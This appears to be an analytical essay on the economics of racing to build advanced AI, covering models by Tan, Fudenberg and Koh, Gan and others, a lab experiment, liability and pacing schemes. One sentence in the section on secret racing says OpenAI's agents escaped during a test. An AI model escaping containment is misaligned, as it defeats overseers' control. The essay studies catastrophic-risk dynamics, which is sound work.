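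A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures the enmity between teams. It is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

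safety level = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 80% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 60% |

The fear of disaster does restrain these teams, and two teams with moderate enmity take every precaution. Whether it would restrain companies depends on whose interests count. If only the winner of a race survives in business, the losing company's shareholders get nothing, just as they would in a catastrophe, so their enmity (*e*) is 1. The company's employees would much prefer losing their jobs to dying, so their enmity is lower. If it were 0.1, even five teams would take every precaution.

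More teams usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the relative importance of skill, at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With μ at 5, it lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

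Knowing more about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to take risks. With two teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, neither team takes any risk if all capabilities are unknown. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe does not affect when competitors deploy. Tan writes mainly about the United States and China, but the same algebra applies to two companies.

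Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it, so a developer prefers to lead whenever

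*V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In the following example, the follower gets nothing, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and is worth 40 if it is safe.

| | Catastrophe costs each side 200 | Catastrophe costs each side 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −18 | −58 |
| Let the rival deploy | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 22 | 22 |
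| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| AI value above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| AI value above which deploying is worthwhile | 62.5 | 112.5 |

A developer with no rival would wait to deploy until the AI was worth 62.5, or 112.5 in the second column. Competing developers deploy before it is worth even 40, because each expects the other to move first. One of them deploys as soon as the value reaches 12.5, where leading and following are equally bad. With *D* at 200, each then has an expected payoff of −40, although each would have had 0 if neither had deployed.

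The range between the two thresholds is the *suicide region*, in which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A more damaging catastrophe widens the region because it raises only the upper threshold. Tan's algebra contains a slip in the condition for the region to exist. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct condition, which is that *D* must exceed *IS* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). If the follower gets nothing, any risk of catastrophe is enough for the region to exist.

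A smaller disaster would probably make developers wait longer, as many people hope, but not nearly long enough to make deployment worthwhile. Tan argues that it would not slow them down, because it would raise their estimate of *D*, which has no effect on when they deploy. But an accident is more likely to teach them that AI is harder to control than they thought, which would lower their estimate of π. If that estimate fell from 80 to 40 percent, the value at which they deploy would rise from 12.5 to 25.

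Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys, so that it doesn't cancel out. In the formula, the developer pays it if the AI proves unsafe. The liability has to be 2*D*, or 400 when *D* is 200, to make the developer wait as long as someone who counted both sides' losses would. If the follower gets nothing, a liability of *D* is enough to close the suicide region, because the developer would then wait until its own expected payoff was positive. If the two sides are companies, neither figure includes the public's losses.

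Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that ended the world, so Tan would require developers to post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because that loss would be certain, the collateral could be smaller than a liability that applies only after harm occurs. In the example, losing 80 for certain deters as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 400. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral on the scale of global ruin. A smaller sum would still help, since a liability of 50 would double the value at which developers deploy, from 12.5 to 25. Kapelko objects that the scheme would need an authority with the power to compel developers, and that none exists worldwide.

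### When waiting makes a difference

The cancellation is exact only if the risk is the same whichever developer deploys first. Tan gives both sides the same deployment date and the same chance of safety, so a developer gains no safety by standing aside. Suppose instead that its rival is some months behind and uses that time to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 85 percent. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, and a larger one favours restraint. The advantage of deploying first falls from 22 to 12 when *D* is 200, and to 2 when *D* is 400. Above 440, the developer would rather let its rival deploy first.

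The loss also stops cancelling if standing aside means that nobody deploys. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyses this case. Against a rival that has stopped, building is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit on acceptable risk is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 percent. The post treats nine as a conservative figure, which seems right for human beings. For shareholders, though, the possible gain can easily exceed the possible loss. If winning would raise a company's value from 100 to 1,000, they could gain 900 and lose only 100, so they would accept any risk below 90 percent.

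Other researchers also think fear of catastrophe can have some effect. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation between states becomes more stable once the perceived harm of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between states a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Tan's comparison leaves out this effect because in it the rival is about to deploy anyway.

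Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region applies to a race already under way. Tan's assumption is roughly true for a single developer today. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stopped alone would give the world only a few months of safety research. But if all of them could stop together, the full size of the catastrophe would matter to their decision.

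### Developers who trust themselves most

Developers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. An earlier draft of Tan's paper, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), reports estimates of about 20 percent from Amodei and Elon Musk, while the median AI researcher in a large survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent. Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", according to the LessWrong post. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer who puts the risk at 20 percent would stop if the others did, but one who puts it at 5 percent would carry on. The others then follow the more optimistic developer, and nobody can prove that developer wrong because, as Häggström points out, there are no reliable estimates of the risk. He thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it.

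A developer that fears catastrophe may race even harder if it thinks its rivals are more careless. Suppose it believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. In the example with *D* at 200, the expected loss from letting the rival lead is now 60 rather than 40, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 22 to 42. Tan calls the extra 20 the *saviour premium*. It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. The developer would deploy even if its AI had no commercial value, to keep its rival from going first.

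Fear of catastrophe would restrain a developer that instead believed its rival's AI was safer. If it gave its own AI a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent, it would expect −42 from leading and −40 from following, so it would let the rival lead. But Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have each justified their company's speed by saying they are more careful than their rivals, and at most one of them can be the most careful. If an accident convinced such a leader that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 400 rather than 200, the saviour premium would double to 40, and the company would have even more reason to hurry.

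## When can rival firms hold each other back without a government?

Developers that would not stop alone might stop if their rivals also stopped. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

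Their exchange opens *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which the two economists wrote a month before *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In both papers, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms need an enforceable agreement to hold back. If each firm can see what the other is doing, the prospect of its rival's response might be enough to restrain it.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

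*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its progress so far. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 and sets a *safety threshold*, the highest capability that is safe at a given time. This threshold keeps rising, unlike the permanent ceiling in the HackerNoon essay. Firms that pace stay at the threshold by developing AI at speed *g*.

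There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Growth rate of a firm's profit if it races and its rival stands still | 2 |
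| β | Rate at which its profit shrinks if it stands still and its rival races | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate: how quickly future profit loses value | 3 |
| *g* | Speed of safety research | 0.5 |

Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Development costs nothing. The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster occurs above the threshold. A hazard of 0.9, for example, means a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard may rise as firms get further ahead of safety research, but the arithmetic is simplest if it is constant.

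Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, the value of each firm's future profits, per unit of current profit, is

pacing = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4

If both race, profits grow twice as fast, but the hazard reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate:

racing = 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + hazard) = 1 ÷ (2 + hazard)

The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.5. A firm must also consider what happens if it slows down and its rival doesn't. If the leader keeps to the threshold while its rival races but is too far behind to catch up, the leader gets 1 ÷ (*r* + β − *g*α), or 0.333.

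| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.333 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the dividing lines are

lower limit = (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5

upper limit = (1 − *g*)α = 1.0

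A firm that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − *g*. Its profit then grows faster by the lower limit if its rival also speeds up, and by the upper limit if its rival's speed stays the same. A firm gains by racing when the extra growth exceeds the hazard. At 0.9, the hazard is too great for the firms to gain by racing together, but a firm whose rival races anyway still does better by racing too.

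### When firms have nothing to agree on

At a hazard of 0.4, both firms do better if they both race than if they both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can secure a payoff of 0.417 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise or threat could persuade it to accept a payoff of 0.4. In a footnote, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a game Deadlock if both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing. An enforceable agreement to pace wouldn't help, because neither firm would want to sign it.

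These numbers are hard to relate to a real company because a discount rate of 3 makes profit one unit of time later worth only 5 percent as much. Annual rates are easier to judge. Suppose a developer's profit would roughly double each year if it alone raced (α = 0.7) and fall by 45 percent if only its rival raced (β = 0.6). Also suppose that it discounts future profit at 15 percent a year and that safety research moves at half the developers' top speed. The lower limit is then about a 5 percent chance of disaster a year, and the upper limit is about 30 percent.

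These rates are illustrative, but they show how much danger profit-seeking firms might accept. At a risk of 4 percent a year, both firms would choose to race, although the risk adds up to one chance in three over ten years. The public would presumably disagree with that choice. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the public's losses, and note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took some of those losses into account.

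The more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the less the two gain by racing together, so a larger β reduces the lower limit but doesn't change the upper limit. Firms that mostly take customers from each other therefore have more to gain from joint restraint, though they may still fail to achieve it.

### When restraint depends on trust

Between the limits, the firms are in an assurance game, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the safety threshold and a rival slightly behind. The hazard rises with distance from the threshold, but racing is worth the same as under a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader slows to the speed of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to speed up again, so it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if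 it had raced from the start. But if the rival also slows down when it draws level, both are permanently safe, and the same formulas give the leader about 0.370.

The leader therefore risks 1.5 percent of its value for a possible gain of about 7 percent. Slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will respond. This is more encouraging than the usual picture, in which a firm that slows down loses everything, but it depends on the leader being able to return to full speed at once and on how much a small lead is worth. If customers all bought from the most capable firm, losing the lead would cost far more.

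Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The pacing strategies are still an equilibrium, but a firm that follows them doesn't always pace, because they also cover cases where AI is already well above the threshold.

In that position, two evenly matched firms compare racing with a pause that lasts until safety research catches up. During the pause, they forgo growth and remain exposed to the danger. With the annual rates above and a disaster risk of 10 percent a year, they would pause for up to about three years. At 6 percent, they would pause for at most about 11 months. If safety research needed longer than that, both would prefer to keep racing. Profit-seeking firms are therefore most willing to hold back when the wait is short, and a developer that thinks safety research is decades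 behind might have no commercial reason to wait.

### How the threat of a race keeps firms in line

A *grim trigger* is a strategy of cooperating until someone breaks the arrangement and then never cooperating again. Here, both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that breaks away gets 0.345 instead of 0.4, so it has no reason to break away. The threat is credible because racing is each firm's best response to a racing rival. Fudenberg and Koh show that under much more general assumptions about profit, provided the hazard never rises above the upper limit, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm would rather pace than race at every stage.

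But carrying out the threat hurts both firms. If one of them broke away briefly and then offered to resume pacing, the other would be tempted to accept. A firm that expected to be forgiven would have less to fear from breaking away.

The economists' main pacing strategy works without permanent punishment. The firm that is behind races only until it draws level. If both firms are then above the threshold, but not too far above it, they pause until safety research catches up. A firm that pulls ahead during the pause bears the added danger and gets no lasting lead. This strategy is easier for developers, who can resume a training run quickly, than for the employers in the AI Layoff Trap model.

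A firm might even gain by convincingly announcing a slower pace. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that competitors should respond to such a commitment by slowing down too.

But cooperation between the two firms could slow the race without keeping AI at a safe level. Fudenberg and Koh show that if racing raises a firm's profit fast enough, both firms can do better by taking turns developing past the safety threshold than by pacing. The annual rates above meet that condition at a disaster risk of 10 percent.

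### What rivals cannot see

So far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a developer may have its best model for months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. The rival learns about the model only at release, when the model also starts to earn money and create danger.

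A firm can now race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both have the same top speed. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is still worth 0.4, and secret racing is worth more the longer the rival takes to respond.

| Lag before the rival can see progress | Value of racing in secret |
|---|---|
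| None | 0.345 |
| 0.30 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1.00 | 0.410 |

Once the lag exceeds about 0.61, the threat of a race no longer deters secret racing. Both firms would still be better off if both paced, but neither can rely on the other to do so, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. Permanent pacing fails below the lower limit, however short the lag. At or above the upper limit, it can last however long the lag, because a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival would never find out.

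With the annual rates, pacing is possible with a lag of up to about 18 months if the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year, but only four months if the risk is 6 percent. A few months of secrecy could therefore prevent pacing when the danger is moderate.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done something similar. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The risk report covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, when its newest information was about seven weeks old. That may be recent enough for firms to pace their development, but the reports would also have to continue and show how fast each company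 was moving. Companies may also hesitate to share that information directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter safety cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial.

The assumption that models become dangerous only on release is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret faces the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival also faces that risk and doesn't know it has a reason to respond.

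### When stopping is permanent

Better information doesn't always help if firms cannot restart. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at some finite level of capability. If they take long enough to find out, racing forever is also an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices.

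Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival is the type that will never stop. In one example, the danger is extreme and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together, though racing forever is also possible.
- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race forever.
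- If it takes less than about 0.6 units, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

When firms learn moderately quickly whether a rival has stopped racing, restraint becomes harder. Each firm loses little by waiting to check, so it is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. When firms learn very quickly, one can safely stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will do so almost at once.

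Which paper applies depends on what the developers are asked to do. Anthropic's six-week delay was easy to reverse, and the September model fits pauses of that kind better, so more transparency should help. A developer that disbanded its research teams would be closer to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*. Hassabis and Amodei were talking about a pause, which is the easier case.

### What the model leaves out

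The September model has only two firms, whereas several developers compete at the frontier. Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which nobody can measure that precisely in practice. If one developer estimates the threshold to be a few months higher than its rival does, it may believe it is pacing while the rival thinks it has broken away. A grim trigger would then start a race that neither wanted. Developers would need to agree on a test of what is safe before they could tell whether anyone had gone too far.

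The firms cannot influence the speed of safety research either. Faster safety research reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the limits would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.9, which left both outcomes possible before, would then rule out universal racing.

Real developers do much of the safety research themselves. They could divert computing power to it during a pause, which would shorten the wait. But because the threshold is shared, each would also benefit from its rival's research and might leave the work to the rival. Adding that choice to the model could make cooperation easier or harder, and Fudenberg and Koh's results don't settle which.

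### An AI race in the laboratory

Even if restraint is an equilibrium, people may not reach it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants act as rival technology companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the research platform Prolific, and their main analysis covers 338.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players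 split the prize.

Unsafe development also created a risk of a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race, though only players who won or tied could suffer one. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum.

The rules imply the following expected earnings over nine rounds:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
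|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At 10 percent, the players stood to gain slightly more if both raced than if both held back. At 60 and 90 percent, they would have done much better if both had stayed Safe. But a single Unsafe choice could beat a rival that always played Safe, so joint restraint required some threat of retaliation, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

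From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. A participant's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict Unsafe choices either, though they had expected it to.

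The gap between the 10 percent group and the others is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and may not be due to the risk. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. When the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences in risk have no statistically significant effect.

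The rival's last move was a better predictor. After a rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would also choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 70 percent. But this result came from an exploratory analysis, and it was weaker after adjusting for some pairs being more aggressive throughout. With that adjustment, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by only about a third for a participant who had just played Safe, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

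The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect is significant only in some versions of the analysis. In the simplest version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to take risks. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe carried no penalty for anyone who went on to lose.

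The experiment also provides little evidence about shared catastrophe, because one player's Unsafe choices could never destroy the other's earnings. Nobody had to consider the danger that a rival created. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much more carefully people would have behaved without one. A stranger playing for £2 also lacks the lawyers, investors and safety staff who influence a company's decisions.

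The experiment offers some evidence against relying on transparency alone. Participants saw their rival's choice immediately after every round, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time when joint restraint would have earned them far more. Unlike companies, they couldn't talk to each other or make commitments. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns next. For AI developers, it would be at least as useful to test a disaster that could wipe out both players' earnings, whichever player caused it.

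## How much speed does competition add, and does the number of rivals matter?

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several firms paying for research into the same invention. Each firm succeeds at a random date, which comes sooner on average if it spends more, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes earlier. Suppose the prize is worth 100, firms discount future money at 5 percent a year, and a firm must spend 12 for an average wait of ten years or 48 for an average wait of five. Two competing firms then spend 12 each, and the first success takes five years on average. Four firms spend about 8.5 each, and the average wait falls to about three years. If a single owner controlled both firms in the two-firm case, it would spend only 5 on each and wait almost eight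 years on average.

The owner is more patient because it gets the prize whichever firm wins. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that a separate firm wants the whole prize, whereas the owner values a firm's success only for the time it saves over what the other firms would have achieved. Competition in research can therefore push innovation beyond the level that is best for society, as Dasgupta and Stiglitz found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980). The harm in these models is mostly wasted money, but firms have much more to lose by hurrying if speed can also cause a disaster.

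### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan combines a race of this kind with a shared risk of catastrophe. Three equal developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they survive, each has a business worth 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3 for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

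Slowing down helps because it leaves more time for safety research. In the model, a year of this research removes almost two thirds of the hazard at every later stage. But slowing down also means the world spends longer with each dangerous AI system. If safety research didn't reduce the hazard, only this second effect would remain, and even a single owner of all three developers would have no reason to slow down.

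Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, chosen to maximise the developers' combined value.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

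A share of 0.06 percent would not be a complete halt, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do with it. After 69 months they would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06 percent of that would exceed all the computing power they began with. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate, though, if they hardly used them for research.

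The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project and calls illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing developers devote half of their computing power to research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The model can estimate how much difference a common rule would make in that scenario, but it provides no evidence that the scenario is right.

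### Impatience, shared danger and the prize

Developers in Gan's model hurry because they are impatient, they are competing for the prize, and part of the hazard they create falls on others. Because they are impatient, they discount the payoff by 0.25 percent for each month of delay.

The contest adds much more than impatience does. When the three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and a month's head start raises that to about 35 percent. Since the prize is worth 3, the extra chance is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of a developer's expected value of 2. Impatience brings the total gain from arriving a month earlier to 2.75 percent.

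Because of the hazard externality, a developer waits only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least three times that much hazard, or 8.25 percent. A reduction of that size would raise the chance of survival from 25 to about 27 percent. Under a common rule, an increase from 25 to 25.06 percent would be enough to justify the delay.

Gan divides the 8.25 into 0.25 for impatience, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Two thirds of the contest's 7.5 arises only because each developer ignores two thirds of the danger, so this split overstates how much the contest matters by itself. The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, as the chances of catastrophe show.

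| | Speed improves the chance of the prize | Speed makes no difference to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer counts a third of the hazard it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Developer counts all of it** | 33% | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest alone would eliminate 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If developers already took into account all the hazard they added, removing the contest would eliminate only 27 points, or 39 percent. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65 percent of the increase to the contest. The average is a reasonable convention, but either removing the contest or making developers account for all the hazard they add would prevent most of the added danger.

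Gan fits the contest to an assumed speed, so any other reason for haste would be included in these figures as part of the contest. If real developers hurry because their leaders think the danger is small, or because they enjoy the work, their haste would still be attributed to the prize.

### How the results change with the assumptions

The level of danger matters most. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, so the hazard externality has the larger effect. Gan's formulas imply that a common rule would then lengthen the period to about 48 months.

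Below a risk of about 12 percent, the calibration breaks down because impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past the assumed research share, even with no prize. At a 5 percent risk, a common rule would take only about 22 months, and developers with no prize to win would finish in under 15. The median AI researcher also puts the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent, though that estimate isn't conditional on a rapid takeoff, which should be more dangerous. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about how much delay would be profitable, even for an industry that acted as one.

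The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same total danger into less time makes every month more dangerous, so developers gain more by hurrying through. In a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals spent half their computing power on research would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. Competition still matters when the calibration fails. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it, the developers race even harder and finish in seven months.

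The contest could be weaker than in Gan's baseline, where a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. An article on Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks and rivals quickly copy it, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. If the contest were half as strong, racing developers would use 8 percent of their computing power for research, take about 29 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as strong, they would use 95 percent for research and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

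Racing developers would offset part of the benefit of better safety research by doing more capability research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent, compared with 63 percent if developers kept the same pace. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it audits safety without limiting speed.

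### More developers, faster research

With two developers in Gan's model, each has only one rival to beat and counts half of the hazard it adds rather than a third. A single developer has no rival to beat and counts all of the hazard it adds, so it chooses the pace that the common rule would set.

| Number of developers | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
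|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The last row looks doubtful because its developers spend 95 percent of their computing power on research and 5 percent on safety, which leaves none for serving customers. Gan's calculation omits revenue from customers, but a real developer needs that revenue to pay for its chips, and having to earn it would slow its research.

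The table also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer added its own hazard, each one's share of the prize would eventually become so small that each might do less research. Total hazard still rose with the number of developers in every case that Gan calculated with up to five developers.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* using a different model. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each firm splits its portion between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

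Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026) that, past a certain number of firms, the race continues even though firms stand to lose from building AGI, because leaving would not protect them from a catastrophe. This is the same trap as Tan's suicide region, but here the number of competitors determines whether it occurs.

The number of rivals also determines whether limiting firms' resources improves safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. In a crowded market they also make it more dangerous, but with few firms they can make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

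Counting competitors is harder than these models suggest, because a firm that is far behind may not affect the leader. In Loury's model no firm gets ahead, since past research doesn't improve a firm's chances today. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues changed that assumption in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Suppose two firms would both lose money if they competed to the end. If the follower can never overtake, it gives up as soon as it is even slightly behind, and the leader carries on alone. If the follower might overtake, because research has several stages or because firms learn of each other's progress late, both compete hard while they are close.

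*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) adds that new firms should not change the leader's pace if they are far enough behind. A dozen small AI companies may therefore affect that pace less than one company that could soon take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have each lost ground to the other within a year, which suggests that both still have a reason to hurry.

### When one developer slows down alone

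If one of Gan's three developers unilaterally cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of it comes from the developer's own restraint, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't responded.

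According to the same formulas, this restraint would make the developer finish about four years after its rivals and reduce its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1 percent. In the table, 100 is each developer's expected value in a full race.

| | Developer that slows first | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 100 | 100 |
| One slows alone | 80 | 210 |
| All three follow the common rule | 330 | 330 |

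The developer that slows makes everyone more likely to survive but ends up a fifth poorer, while its rivals more than double their value. All three would be far richer under the common rule, but if one returned to full speed while the others kept to the rule, it would gain about another 40 percent. With only these two speeds to choose from, racing pays better whatever the others do, so this is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on developers choosing one research share for the whole period, which prevents them from adjusting their speed in response to a rival's, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

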